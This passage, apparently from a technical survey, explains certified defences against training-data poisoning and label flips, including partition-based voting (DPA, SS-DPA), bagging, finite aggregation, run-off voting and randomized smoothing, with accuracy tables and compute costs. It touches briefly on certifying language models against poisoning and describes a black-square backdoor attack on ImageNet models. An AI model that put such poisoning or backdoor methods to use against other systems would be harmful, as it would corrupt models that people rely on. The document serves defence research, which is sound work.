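The vote count alone cannot certify a radius larger than r. It is consistent with a case where r + 1 of the models that vote for the winner each switch to the strongest rival after a single flip, which would change the prediction. The formula is therefore the best possible black-box certificate for this kind of ensemble, just as the bound by Lee and colleagues is the best possible for smoothing when only the vote share is known.

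### What the training procedure must guarantee

The proof assumes that a part with unchanged labels always produces the same model. If two training runs on the same data could give different models, untouched parts could also change their votes, and r flips could change more than r votes. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) extend DPA to overlapping training sets in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. They name determinism as the only requirement on the base classifier and call it "hardly an issue". Making neural network training deterministic still takes some care.

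Networks learn from examples in small batches, so the order of the data affects the result. Levine and Feizi remove this dependence by sorting the examples in each part before training. They also fix the random seed, a number that determines every random choice in training, such as the network's starting weights and how images are cropped. They do the same when learning the shared features.

Fixing the random seed does not always make training repeatable. Levine and Feizi used the PyTorch software library, and according to its documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026), some operations can give different results from run to run unless the user switches on deterministic alternatives, which are often slower. One optional feature times several algorithms and keeps the fastest, so it may choose a different one on the next run. Even with every precaution, PyTorch does not guarantee identical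 results across software releases or different processors.

The certificate requires training to give the same result each time on one machine, but not on different hardware. *OPEN-1B* (2026), an account of a language-model training run that outsiders can audit, calls the first property determinism and distinguishes it from the second, which is stricter. Processors round after each addition, so two chips that add the same numbers in different orders can get slightly different sums. The certificate compares the actual training run with an imagined run on the clean labels, which can take place on the same machine. Only someone who wants to recheck the votes on other hardware needs the stricter property. However, a defender who trains the models on several machines should assign parts to machines without looking at the labels.

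Information must not leak between parts either. Levine and Feizi found a small leak in the code they built on, which rescaled images using constants computed from the whole training set, even for models trained on one part. Under general poisoning, one inserted image would have changed those constants for every model, so Levine and Feizi computed the constants separately for each part. Label flips can't affect these constants, but they could affect a learning rate or stopping time that the defender tuned on all the labels, and a single flip might then change all k models. The defender should fix such settings in advance or choose them separately within each part.

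The theorem for SS-DPA also assumes that the training set doesn't contain the same input twice with different labels. If it did, and the defender used labels to order the copies in the sorted list, a flip could swap them and change two parts. Levine and Feizi checked that none of their datasets contains such duplicates. For datasets that do, they suggest sending all copies of an input to the same part and counting any change to their labels as one flip. A defender could easily need this for a collection of emails or short messages.

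Training can be deterministic even if the models use different seeds. Levine and Feizi seed each model with the number of its part, after comparing this with a common seed on MNIST. In the table, base accuracy is the average accuracy of the individual models.

| k | Seeds | Base accuracy | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | same | 82.31% | 94.45% | 501 |
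| 1,200 | distinct | 80.77% | 95.62% | 485 |
| 3,000 | same | 59.33% | 91.60% | 663 |
| 3,000 | distinct | 57.65% | 93.90% | 645 |

With distinct seeds, the individual models are slightly less accurate but the vote is more accurate. At k = 3,000, distinct seeds raise the vote's accuracy by 2.3 percentage points but reduce the number of certified flips by 18. Levine and Feizi conclude that a common seed makes the models misclassify the same images, perhaps because they all crop their few training images in the same way. They have no explanation for the lower base accuracy with distinct seeds. On CIFAR-10, where the base classifiers are linear models on SimCLR features, the choice of seeds made almost no difference.

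### More parts, fewer labels per model

A class can lead by at most k votes, which happens when the vote is unanimous, so no certificate can exceed k/2 flips. Certifying hundreds of flips therefore takes many hundreds of models, and each added part leaves every model fewer labels to train on. The table shows this trade-off in Levine and Feizi's experiments.

| Data and method | k | Examples per part | Base accuracy | Accuracy of the vote | Median certified robustness |
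|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SS-DPA | 50 | 1,000 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10, SS-DPA | 250 | 200 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10, SS-DPA | 1,000 | 50 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |
| MNIST, SS-DPA | 1,200 | 50 | 80.77% | 95.62% | 485 |
| MNIST, SS-DPA | 3,000 | 20 | 57.65% | 93.90% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10, DPA | 50 | about 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, DPA | 250 | about 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
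| CIFAR-10, DPA | 1,000 | about 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none |

The figures for DPA count inserted or removed images, but they hold for label flips too, because the pixel sum ignores labels.

With SS-DPA on CIFAR-10, the ceiling limits the certificate at k = 50 and k = 250, because the models agree so often that the median is about as high as it can go. At k = 1,000 the models are weaker, and the median reaches 78% of the ceiling. On MNIST the median falls from 81% of the ceiling at k = 1,200 to 43% at k = 3,000, so two and a half times as many models certify only a third more flips.

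The tie correction slightly lowers the ceiling for most classes. At k = 50, a unanimous vote certifies 25 flips for the class with the smallest index but only 24 for any other class, because half of 49 rounds down to 24. Fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 test images can therefore have a certified radius of 25, although the table gives 25 as the median. Levine and Feizi probably report the smallest number of flips at which certified accuracy falls below 50%, which is one more than the number that half of the images can withstand.

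Dividing the training set into more parts can make the certificates smaller if the models don't use features learned without labels. On CIFAR-10, DPA trains each model from scratch on the images in its part. Going from 50 parts to 250 raises the largest possible certificate from 25 to 125 but lowers the median certificate from 9 to 5, because the models disagree too much. With about 50 images per part, base accuracy is 23.20%, compared with 75.83% for models that have the same number of labels but use SimCLR features.

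The vote can be far more accurate than the individual models. On MNIST with k = 3,000, the models average 57.65% accuracy, while the vote reaches 93.90%. Wrong votes are split among nine classes, so the correct class can win without a majority. Levine and Feizi note that the vote would almost always be right if the models' errors were independent, and that voting would not improve accuracy if all the models made the same errors.

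The radius is also larger when the wrong votes are spread over several classes. Suppose 758 of 1,000 models vote for the winning class. If the other 242 all vote for the same rival, the radius is about 258. If their votes are spread evenly over nine rivals, it is about 365. The CIFAR-10 median of 392 is higher than both, which is possible because base accuracy averages over easy images, where nearly all the models agree, and hard ones.

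Some datasets have too few labels to divide into many parts. Gosch and colleagues tested partitioning on Cora-ML, a network of scientific papers in seven classes, with 40% of the papers available for training. With 281 parts, each model would be trained on about four labels, fewer than there are classes, and no certificate could exceed 140 flips. With only 80 parts, accuracy was about 40%, compared with 78.77% for one model trained on all the labels. To address this, they have each model use the labels in its own part to predict labels for other papers, then train on its most confident predictions. A flipped label still affects only one model, because no model uses predictions from another part.

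A large dataset doesn't always allow many parts either. Wang and Feizi ran DPA on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training photographs, using images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. A single model reached 52.53% accuracy, a vote of three models 35.92% and a vote of 16 models 18.29%. Even a unanimous vote of 16 certifies at most eight changes. To estimate the largest workable k, they suggest dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples one model needs for acceptable accuracy. The defender can find that number by training single models on small fractions of the data. But if those fractions include labels that an attacker could change, flips might alter the choice of k, which would rearrange every part. The theorem holds for a fixed k, so the defender should choose it using separate, trusted labels.

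In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture that a limit of this form applies to every defence. If the best learning method needs m clean examples for an accurate prediction, no defence can tolerate more than about n/m poisoned examples in a training set of n. They prove this for several idealised tasks, against an attacker who can insert and remove examples. DPA with k close to n/m would come within a constant factor of the limit, so certifying more changes would depend on finding models that learn from fewer examples. To test this, they trained the base classifiers on more heavily altered copies of the images. On CIFAR-10, the classifiers then needed about half as much data for the same accuracy. With k increased to match, DPA certified roughly twice as many changes at similar accuracy. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs, it certified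 more than three times as many.

Label-free features reduce the number of labels needed in the same way, in one experiment to a single label per model. For MNIST 1 versus 7, Levine and Feizi set k to 13,007, the number of training labels. They first sorted the unlabelled images into two clusters by similarity. Each model uses the label of one training image. It gives a test image the same label if both images are in the same cluster, and the opposite label otherwise. The vote is right for 95.5% of test images, and every prediction has a certified radius of 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of the labels. By the vote formula, this radius corresponds to 12,456 votes against 551. The result depends on how easy the task is. The two clusters already match the two digits closely, so the labels are needed only to show which cluster is which digit.

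### The assumption that one flip captures a model

The certificate allows for the worst case, in which the attacker controls the vote of every model trained on a flipped label. Ghitu and Wicker (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, where language models vote in the same way on the next word or word fragment. They assume that an attacker who changes one training example can switch that model's vote to any option. They certify a prediction against r changes if the leading option is at least 2r + 1 votes ahead, which amounts to assuming that every tie goes to the rival.

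The assumption is generally more pessimistic when each model has more labels. In the experiment with one label per model, it is exactly right, because flipping a model's only label always reverses its vote. Flipping 5,953 well-chosen labels would therefore change the prediction, so the certificate of 5,952 is exact. A CIFAR-10 model at k = 50 has 1,000 labels, and flipping one of them will rarely change its vote, but the certificate is still calculated as if it always did.

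Wang and Feizi's attack on their own ImageNet models suggests how large the difference can be. They put a black square on 32 randomly chosen training images and gave them all the same wrong label, so that a model trained on them would assign that label to any image with the square. The attack worked on 70.27% of test images against a single model and on 22.51% against a vote of 16 models. Random assignment spreads 32 images over about 14 of the 16 parts, so the attack on the vote would have succeeded almost every time if one poisoned image were enough to make a model give the wrong label. But Wang and Feizi did not search for the most harmful images, and a better attack might need fewer per model.

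Mohgaonkar and colleagues state that the radius r is exact if at least r + 1 of the models voting for the winner would each switch to the same runner-up after one flip. This can't be determined from the votes alone, but a white-box certificate can check how many flips each model withstands. If every model in the example with 600 votes needed at least two flips to change its vote, the prediction would survive 381 flips instead of 190.

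## Why does leaving labels out work differently from flipping them at random?

DPA trains each base classifier on only about n/k of the n labels and deletes the rest. Deleting labels is also a kind of noise, so DPA is closely related to randomized smoothing. Both methods take a vote over altered versions of the label list, but smoothing alters the list by flipping some labels at random. DPA also uses k fixed subsets instead of random draws, and each label appears in exactly one subset.

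### Missing labels and false labels

With two classes, flipping each label with probability q is equivalent to deleting it with probability 2q and replacing each deleted label with a coin toss, because half of the tosses reproduce the original label. With 1,000 labels and q = 0.4, the defender keeps about 200 labels and replaces the other 800 with coin tosses. About 400 of the tosses match the original, so the model trains on about 600 unchanged labels and 400 flipped ones, with nothing to mark which are which. If the defender deletes the 800 labels without replacing them, the model trains on only 200 labels, but all of them are unchanged.

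A list with some labels left out is at least as useful for learning as one with some labels flipped at random. Anyone can turn the first list into the second by filling the gaps with coin tosses, but nobody can undo this.

The idea of deletion came from work on attacks that alter a few pixels of a test image. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) classified many copies of an image, each with only a few randomly chosen pixels kept and the rest blanked out, and took a vote. They encoded each greyscale pixel as two values, its brightness v and 1 − v, and set both to zero for a blank so that the network could distinguish a blank from black. With 45 of 784 pixels kept, the vote was about 97% accurate on MNIST and had a median certificate of 8 changed pixels, compared with 4 for the method of Lee and colleagues, which replaces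 pixels with random values. On ImageNet the medians were 16 pixels with deletion and 1 with random replacement. In the DPA paper, Levine and Feizi attribute the improvement to the base classifier being able to tell which pixels come from the original image.

Leaving values out probably has a smaller advantage over replacing them at random for labels than for pixels. A colour pixel can take about 16.8 million values, so a random replacement almost never matches the attacker's colour and does little to disguise the attack. A two-class label has only one wrong value, so when random noise changes the label, it makes the same change an attacker would.

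### Coin tosses also hide the attack

Under deletion, a model that trains on an attacked label always trains on the attacker's version, and the certificate counts its vote as lost. Under flip noise, random flipping could have produced the same false label without an attack. With q = 0.4 and a vote share of 0.99, the tight bound for smoothing certifies 33 flips. Deleting each label with probability 0.8 leaves the same share of real labels but certifies only 3 flips at that vote share. A model trains on none of three flipped labels with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so the winner can lose at most 48.8 percentage points of its vote share and keeps just over half. With a fourth flip, it could lose 59 points and fall below half.

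Deletion is therefore useful only if a model can learn from a much smaller share of the labels. On MNIST with k = 1,200, each DPA model uses 50 of the 60,000 labels. In a two-class dataset of this size, flip noise with the same share of real labels would mix 50 real labels with 59,950 random ones. On average, the number of correct labels would exceed half by 25, but its standard deviation would be about 120, so random variation would hide the excess.

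A fairer comparison keeps more real labels under flip noise, so that both methods give a model the same amount of information. By Shannon's measure, 60,000 two-class labels at q = 0.483 carry about as much information about the originals as 50 untouched labels. The table shows roughly how many flips each method then certifies from the same vote share, using the tight bound for flip noise.

| Vote share p | Disjoint parts of 50 labels | Random subsets of 50 labels | Flip noise, q = 0.483 |
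|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 300 | 344 | 98 |
| 0.90 | 480 | 609 | 355 |
| 0.99 | 588 | 802 | 1,170 |

Deletion certifies more flips than flip noise when the vote is divided, but fewer when it is nearly unanimous. A vote over disjoint parts can certify at most 600 flips here, while the radius for flip noise keeps growing as p approaches 1. The comparison probably makes flip noise look better than it is, because a neural network may fit the false labels instead of averaging them out. Using the KL formula in Rosenfeld and colleagues' Algorithm 1 would also lower the values in the last column by about 40%.

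### What disjoint parts cost

Random subsets certify more than disjoint parts at every vote share in the table. Levine and Feizi estimate the difference by calculating how many models an attacker can poison. Suppose that each model trains on s of the n labels and that the attacker flips r labels. A random subset contains at least one flipped label with probability

1 − C(n − r, s)/C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s labels from n. With n = 60,000, s = 50 and r = 200, this is 0.154. With disjoint parts, the attacker does best by putting each flip in a different part, which poisons 200 of the 1,200 models, or 0.167.

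In both cases, the prediction is safe if the winner's lead, as a share of all votes, is more than twice the share of votes that are poisoned. The lead must exceed 30.8% for random subsets and 33.3% for disjoint parts.

The two figures are close because a small number of flips rarely overlap. When two flipped labels fall in the same random subset, the second poisons no additional model. The worst case for disjoint parts has no such overlap, so the poisoned share is simply rs/n. The difference between the two shares is roughly half the square of rs/n, which is about 0.014 for 200 flips. It grows quickly as the attacker flips more labels:

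| Labels flipped | Poisoned share, random subsets | Poisoned share, disjoint parts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.041 | 0.042 |
| 200 | 0.154 | 0.167 |
| 485 | 0.334 | 0.404 |
| 600 | 0.395 | 0.500 |

Levine and Feizi conclude that using disjoint parts instead of random subsets has little effect on the certificates, but their example uses fewer flips than the median of 485 that their method certifies on MNIST with 50 labels per model. A vote lead just large enough to certify 485 flips with disjoint parts would certify about 618 with random subsets, if the defender knew the exact vote shares.

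In practice the defender can't train a model on every subset of 50 labels, because there are about 10^174 of them. The defender has to train on a sample of subsets and allow for sampling error, which lowers the certificate and leaves a small chance that it is wrong. With disjoint parts, 1,200 models give the complete vote, so the certificate holds with certainty.

### Bagging

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, is an old technique in which many models train on random samples of the data and then vote. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved a certificate for it. Each model trains on s examples drawn at random, and the same example may appear more than once. If the winner leads the runner-up by a share L of the votes, the prediction survives changes to any r examples as long as

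2(1 − (1 − r/n)^s) < L.

The left-hand side is again twice the probability that a model is poisoned. Jia and colleagues prove that no larger radius is possible without assumptions about the learning algorithm.

The defender must calculate L from a sample of models. Jia and colleagues train 1,000 models and use them for all 10,000 test images, with at most a 0.1% chance that even one of the certificates is wrong. With ten classes and that limit on error, even a unanimous vote of the 1,000 models shows only that the winner's true share is at least 98.2%. The chance of error also grows as a deployed system classifies more inputs, so the defender must eventually train new models or accept a weaker guarantee.

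With s = 100, bagging certified 91.1% of MNIST test images as correct against arbitrary changes to 100 training examples. Jia and colleagues ran experiments only on general poisoning. Their certificate also covers label flips, since each flip changes one example, but they did not measure how much bagging would gain from features learned from the unlabelled training images.

In one of their comparisons, on MNIST 1 versus 7, bagging certified 96.95% of test images against 50 changed examples, and smoothing certified none. But this smoothing method flipped pixels as well as labels, and its certificate counted a changed example as 785 changes, one for each pixel and one for the label. The result therefore doesn't show how well smoothing defends against an attacker who can only flip labels.

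Wang and colleagues compare published results on CIFAR-10 and find that DPA does better than bagging. With 10 poisoned examples, DPA certified over 46% of test images and the random methods under 40%. The experiments used different networks and slightly different attack models, so sampling error may explain only part of the gap.

Subsampling can also be deterministic with overlapping subsets. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, choose the subsets with a hash function, which limits how many models each poisoned example can reach. They also certify whole test sets by calculating the largest number of predictions that one poisoned training set could change. This removes the assumption that the attacker can mount a separate attack on each test point. Their work also concerns general poisoning.

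### Finite aggregation

Finite aggregation, the extension of DPA by Wang and colleagues, lets training sets overlap without random sampling. The defender chooses a whole number b, hashes the examples into kb small buckets, and sends each bucket to b of kb models. Each model receives b buckets, so on average it has as many examples as a DPA model. A poisoned example can still reach only 1/k of the models.

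The certificate is larger because the defender knows how the models that share a bucket vote. Suppose b = 4 and the models using one bucket cast two votes for the winner, one for the rival and one for a third class. If the attacker makes all four vote for the rival, the winner's lead falls by 2 + 2 + 0 + 1 = 5 votes. The DPA rule would subtract two votes for every model, or 8 in total. To certify r changes, the defender adds up the damage from the r most harmful buckets and checks that the winner still leads.

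In DPA the attacker can target parts whose models vote for the winner. With overlapping sets, there may be no bucket whose models all vote for the winner. If 60% of the models voted for the winner, independently of one another, and b were 16, only about one bucket in 3,500 would feed 16 such models. When the vote is unanimous, every bucket feeds only models that vote for the winner, so overlapping the sets gives no advantage over DPA.

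The results fit this pattern. On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and b = 32, finite aggregation raised certified accuracy at 10 changes from 46.44% to 50.31%. At 20 changes, where only nearly unanimous predictions remain certified, it rose from 19.36% to 19.93%. The ensemble's accuracy without an attack barely changed, but the defender had to train 1,600 models instead of 50. Wang and colleagues tested only general poisoning, but the certificates also cover label flips, for the same reason as in DPA.

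Finite aggregation is the same as DPA when b = 1. As b grows without limit, finite aggregation approaches random subsampling, which takes a vote over all random subsets that include each example with probability 1/k.

### A second vote between the top two classes

In a DPA vote, models that choose neither of the two leading classes add nothing to the winner's lead. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round so that these models count. The first round finds the two classes with the most votes, and in the second, every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

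In the earlier example, DPA certifies a vote of 600 for class 3, 220 for class 5 and 180 for class 1 against 190 flips. Suppose that 120 of the models that voted for class 1 rank class 3 above class 5, and the other 60 rank class 5 above class 3. Class 3 then wins the second round by 720 to 280, and overturning that result takes 221 flips.

An attacker could also try two other routes, and the certificate must cover both:

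- Push class 3 out of the first round by moving two other classes ahead of it. A flip can take a vote from class 3 and give it to one of the two, which lowers one gap by two votes and the other by one. The gaps here are 380 and 420, so this takes about 267 flips.
- Get class 1 into the second round and have it beat class 3 there. Class 1 needs only about 20 flips to catch class 5. If 130 of the models that chose class 5 prefer class 3 to class 1, class 3 would win that contest by 730 to 270, and reversing it would take 230 flips.

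An attacker needs at least 221 flips to change the prediction, so the certified radius is 220. The second round can also reduce the radius. If the models that chose class 1 had split 60 to 120 instead, the second-round result would have been 660 to 340, and the radius would have been 160. Run-off voting helps when most of the remaining models prefer the winner, which is more likely when the winner is correct.

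Rezaei and colleagues found that run-off voting raised DPA's certified accuracy by up to 4.73 percentage points on MNIST and 3.14 on CIFAR-10, without training more models. Run-off voting sometimes lowered accuracy slightly when there was little or no poisoning. They also tested a "boosted" form of DPA, which trains several models on each part with different random seeds and averages their scores. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with k = 50.

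| Method | Models trained | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 46.44% | 33.46% | 19.36% |
| Finite aggregation, b = 32 | 1,600 | 50.31% | 36.03% | 19.93% |
| Finite aggregation with run-off | 1,600 | 52.55% | 38.83% | 21.97% |
| Boosted DPA with run-off, 16 seeds | 800 | 52.71% | 41.51% | 27.47% |
| Boosted DPA with run-off, 32 seeds | 1,600 | 61.51% | 56.13% | 47.61% |

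The abstract reports improvements of up to 27 points over earlier work, which is the difference between 47.61% and 19.93%. Little of this comes from the second vote, which adds at most 3.70 points to boosted DPA on any of the three datasets. In the last row, going from 16 seeds to 32 raised certified accuracy at 20 changes by 20 points, while every other doubling of the seeds changed the result by less than half a point. Some other part of the training probably differed.

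These experiments also concerned general poisoning, with each model trained from scratch on its own part of the data. SS-DPA would probably gain less from overlapping sets or a run-off, because neither can raise the radius above k/2, and SS-DPA's median radius on CIFAR-10 is well below that limit only at k = 1,000.

### Deleting and flipping together

*BagFlip* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) combines both kinds of noise. For each model, the defender draws a random sample of s examples, randomly changes some of the labels, the features or both, and trains on the result. To certify a prediction, BagFlip groups the possible noisy training sets by how many attacked examples they contain and how closely they match the clean and the poisoned data. It then finds the most fragile learning algorithm that has the observed vote share, as in the tight bound for smoothing.

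Adding random flips to deletion has a modest effect against label-flipping attacks. With two classes, 200 attacked labels among 60,000 and models trained on samples of 50, an attack can lower the winning class's vote share by up to 15.4 percentage points under deletion alone. Flipping each sampled label with probability 0.1 reduces this to 12.3 points, because it sometimes restores an attacked label to its original value. But each model then trains on about five false labels out of 50, which may lower the winner's vote share by more than the 3.1 points gained.

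The experiments show a similar trade-off for changes to inputs. When the attacker could alter one pixel in each poisoned MNIST image, BagFlip certified 46.20% of test images with 1% of the training set poisoned, while bagging certified none. When the attacker could change poisoned images completely, bagging did better at every level of poisoning. Without an attack, BagFlip's accuracy was 90.72% and bagging's was 94.54%.

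BagFlip's theory includes a version for label flips alone, and Zhang and colleagues report that BagFlip outperforms the smoothing method of Rosenfeld and colleagues. In another experiment, on MNIST 1 versus 7, the attacker could change either one pixel or the label of each poisoned example, and also one pixel of the test image. BagFlip certified 60% of test images with 0.5% of the training set poisoned, or about 65 examples. This guarantee also covers that many label flips, but a certificate for label flips alone could be stronger.

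In 2026, Mohgaonkar and colleagues combined the two methods in a different way and tested the result on label flips. Each base classifier in their DPA ensemble is a smoothed linear classifier, certified to withstand a certain number of flips. The ensemble's certificate therefore does not have to assume that a single flip can change a base classifier's vote.

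## What do the two methods cost in computation and memory?

DPA trains k models and keeps all of them. Smoothed least squares takes a vote over 2^n label lists but needs only one matrix and a formula. Deep networks don't have such a formula, so smoothing them requires a new training run for every random draw. The table shows how the main computation and memory requirements grow. K is the number of classes, N is the number of random draws, and a network pass means running one input through a neural network.

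| Method | Training | Prediction and certificate | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPA, separate networks | k networks on n/k examples each | k network passes | k networks |
| SS-DPA, linear classifiers on shared features | about ndK operations per pass over the labels | one network pass, then kdK operations | one network and kdK numbers |
| Smoothed least squares | about nd² + d³ operations | one network pass, nd operations, then n per optimisation step for each pair of classes | one network and nd numbers |
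| Smoothing by sampling | N networks on n examples each | N network passes | N networks |

The second and third rows leave out the training of the feature network, which both methods need and which happens once.

### Training the DPA ensemble

Each DPA model is trained on only 1/k of the labels, so the k models together process about as much data as one model trained on everything. Levine and Feizi report the average training time per part on a single GPU, so the total is k times that figure.

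| Data and method | k | Minutes per part | Total on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SS-DPA | 50 | 0.94 | 47 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, SS-DPA | 250 | 0.43 | 1.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10, SS-DPA | 1,000 | 0.33 | 5.5 hours |
| MNIST, SS-DPA | 1,200 | 0.15 | 3 hours |
| MNIST, SS-DPA | 3,000 | 0.16 | 8 hours |
| CIFAR-10, DPA | 50 | 1.49 | 1.2 hours |
| CIFAR-10, DPA | 1,000 | 0.30 | 5 hours |
| MNIST, DPA | 3,000 | 0.27 | 13.5 hours |

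The totals rise with k because every model carries a fixed overhead, which Levine and Feizi also mention. For SS-DPA on CIFAR-10, the three times per part fit a straight line almost exactly, with 0.30 minutes per model plus 0.00064 minutes per label. The work that depends on the labels therefore takes about 32 minutes at any k, while the overhead grows from 15 minutes at k = 50 to five hours at k = 1,000, about nine-tenths of the total. Better software could probably remove much of this overhead, since fitting a linear classifier to 50 labels takes very little arithmetic.

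The parts don't depend on one another, so the defender can also train them in parallel. Eight GPUs would reduce the 5.5 hours to about 41 minutes.

The SS-DPA times exclude feature learning, which probably takes more computation than training the classifiers at k = 50. For CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi trained the SimCLR feature network for 1,000 passes over the images. SimCLR processes two altered copies of each image per pass, or 100 million copies in all. They trained each linear classifier for 100 passes over its own part of the data, or 5 million images for the whole ensemble. Smoothed least squares needs the same kind of features, so counting feature learning wouldn't favour either method.

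Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, measured the electricity DPA uses when training ResNet-32 image networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 with a desktop computer. Going from 15 parts to 500 raised consumption by more than 200 watt-hours, an increase of over 10%. They compared only these two settings, but such a modest increase makes sense because the models, though 33 times as many, still process the same amount of data between them. The drop in accuracy, from just over 80% to about 50%, was a much bigger drawback.

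### Storing and running the models

If the models are separate networks, every test input must pass through all of them. For DPA on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi used the Network-in-Network architecture, which has about a million weights and takes up about 4 MB at the usual four bytes per weight. A thousand of these networks need about 4 GB, and 3,000 need about 12 GB.

SS-DPA on CIFAR-10 needs far less computation and memory than 1,000 separate networks would, because its classifiers share one ResNet-18. This 18-layer image network takes up about 45 MB and turns each image into 512 features. A linear classifier for ten classes then has 5,130 weights, so 1,000 classifiers add only about 20 MB. They also add about 5 million multiplications per image to the ResNet-18's roughly 560 million, or less than 1%. A thousand separate ResNet-18s would take up 45 GB and need 1,000 times the computation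 of one.

The base classifiers for MNIST are larger. Each is a Network-in-Network that takes its early layers from the feature network and trains its own final layers. If those final layers are the last of the network's three convolutional blocks, as is usual with RotNet, each classifier has about 0.4 million weights of its own. The table gives estimates for the largest ensembles.

| Ensemble | Shared network | Each model | Total |
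|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SS-DPA, k = 1,000 | 45 MB | 0.02 MB | 65 MB |
| MNIST, SS-DPA, k = 3,000 | 2 MB | 1.6 MB | 5 GB |
| CIFAR-10, DPA, k = 1,000 | none | 4 MB | 4 GB |
| MNIST, DPA, k = 3,000 | none | 4 MB | 12 GB |

A large k doesn't have to require much computation. In the MNIST 1 versus 7 experiment, Levine and Feizi counted how many training labels supported each way of matching the two clusters to the two digits, instead of building the 13,007 models separately. To classify a test image, they only had to find the nearer of two cluster centres.

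After the base classifiers vote, computing the DPA certificate takes a count and a subtraction. White-box certificates take more computation, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues report average times of 5 seconds to almost two minutes per CIFAR-10 test image.

### Using narrower networks

Earlier voting defences used the same network design for every k, so prediction took k times as long as with one network. Wang and Feizi argue that a model trained on less data can be smaller. Most of a network's computation grows with the square of its width, the number of channels in each layer, because each layer combines every input channel with every output channel. Dividing the width by √k therefore divides each model's computation by about k, and the whole ensemble should need about as much computation as one full-width network. The number of weights in these layers falls by the same factor, so the ensemble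 should also need about as much storage as one full-width network.

The test used ImageNet images of 64 by 64 pixels and a single GPU. The last column gives the time to classify all 50,000 validation images in batches of 512.

| k | Width | Total training time | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 5.3 hours | 13.6 seconds |
| 3 | 74 | 3.7 hours | 26.6 seconds |
| 4 | 64 | 3.3 hours | 29.9 seconds |
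| 7 | 48 | 3.0 hours | 44.7 seconds |
| 9 | 42 | 2.9 hours | 56.0 seconds |
| 16 | 32 | 2.9 hours | 77.9 seconds |

Every ensemble took less time to train than the single model, but the savings were much smaller than the rule predicts. If computation fell with the square of the width, 16 models would have trained in about 20 minutes, and prediction would have taken no longer than with one model. Training actually took 2.9 hours, and prediction took almost six times as long as with one model. Wang and Feizi attribute the gap to the parts of the network where computation grows only in proportion to width, especially the final layer, which is large because ImageNet has 1,000 classes. They expect the rule to be more accurate with fewer classes.

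The shorter training times come from the narrower networks, not from partitioning. Wang and Feizi also trained one network of width 64 on all the data, which took 3.4 hours, almost the same as training four networks of that width on a quarter of the data each. The single narrow network was 50.72% accurate, less than two points below the full-width one, while the four networks voting together were 32.06% accurate. A defender who only wants faster training could use a smaller network without partitioning the data.

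### One matrix for smoothed least squares

Smoothed least squares needs almost no computation for training once the features have been computed. For CIFAR-10, Rosenfeld and colleagues reduced the SimCLR features to d = 128 numbers per image. The defender computes the matrix M = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ once, which takes about 1.6 billion multiplications, roughly as many as a ResNet-18 needs to process three images. M is 50,000 × 128 and occupies about 51 MB in double precision (eight bytes per number). For MNIST 1 versus 7, with 13,007 labels and 50 features, it occupies about 5 MB.

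The defender must keep M and all n labels for as long as the system makes predictions, because computing the certificate requires the weight of every training label. An ordinary linear classifier would need only 128 coefficients per class and could discard the training set. For each test image, multiplying M by the image's features takes 6.4 million multiplications and gives the 50,000 weights. Each step of Newton's method then runs through all 50,000 labels.

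With two classes, each test input requires one such optimisation. With K classes, Rosenfeld and colleagues solve one for each of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which makes 45 for ten classes and 499,500 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Most of this work is unnecessary if the penalty is fixed. The predicted class is then the one that ridge regression would choose without noise, so the defender can find it first and compare it only with the other K − 1 classes, which takes nine optimisations for CIFAR-10.

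On most datasets, Rosenfeld and colleagues found no discernible difference between the time to certify an input and the time to classify it with a neural network. Certification took longer on CIFAR-10, but they note that the calculations are easy to run in parallel. The tight bound also needs a one-off calculation, which they say can require a lot of computation. The defender calculates a list of the vote shares needed for each number of flips, then checks every prediction against that list.

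Very low noise rates made the radius hard to compute. The Chernoff bound B on the losing share can be as small as 10⁻¹²², as in the earlier example with 101 labels. Double precision keeps only about 16 digits, so 1 − B rounds to exactly 1 and the radius formula fails. Rosenfeld and colleagues used a higher-precision library, but below q = 10⁻⁴ the precision they needed grew so quickly that the optimisation became too slow. This may have limited their results, because the lowest noise rates they tried gave the largest certificates on some datasets.

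A defender can probably avoid the problem by working with logarithms. Newton's method already minimises log B, and the numerator of the radius formula is

log(4p(1 − p)) = log 4 + log B + log(1 − B).

When B is tiny, the last term is practically zero, and double precision is enough for the other two.

The methods also differ in how much computation a change to the training data requires. Correcting a label means retraining one model in SS-DPA, which takes about 20 seconds in the CIFAR-10 ensemble with k = 1,000. Smoothed least squares with a fixed penalty needs no retraining, because M depends only on the inputs. If the defender adds an image, SS-DPA may require retraining almost the whole ensemble, unless a hash assigns the images to parts. With smoothed least squares, the defender can recompute M quickly.

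### Smoothing deep networks by sampling

Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a general sampling procedure that a defender could apply to deep networks. The defender draws N noisy copies of the training labels, trains a network on each, counts the networks' votes and calculates a lower bound on the vote share p that holds with high probability.

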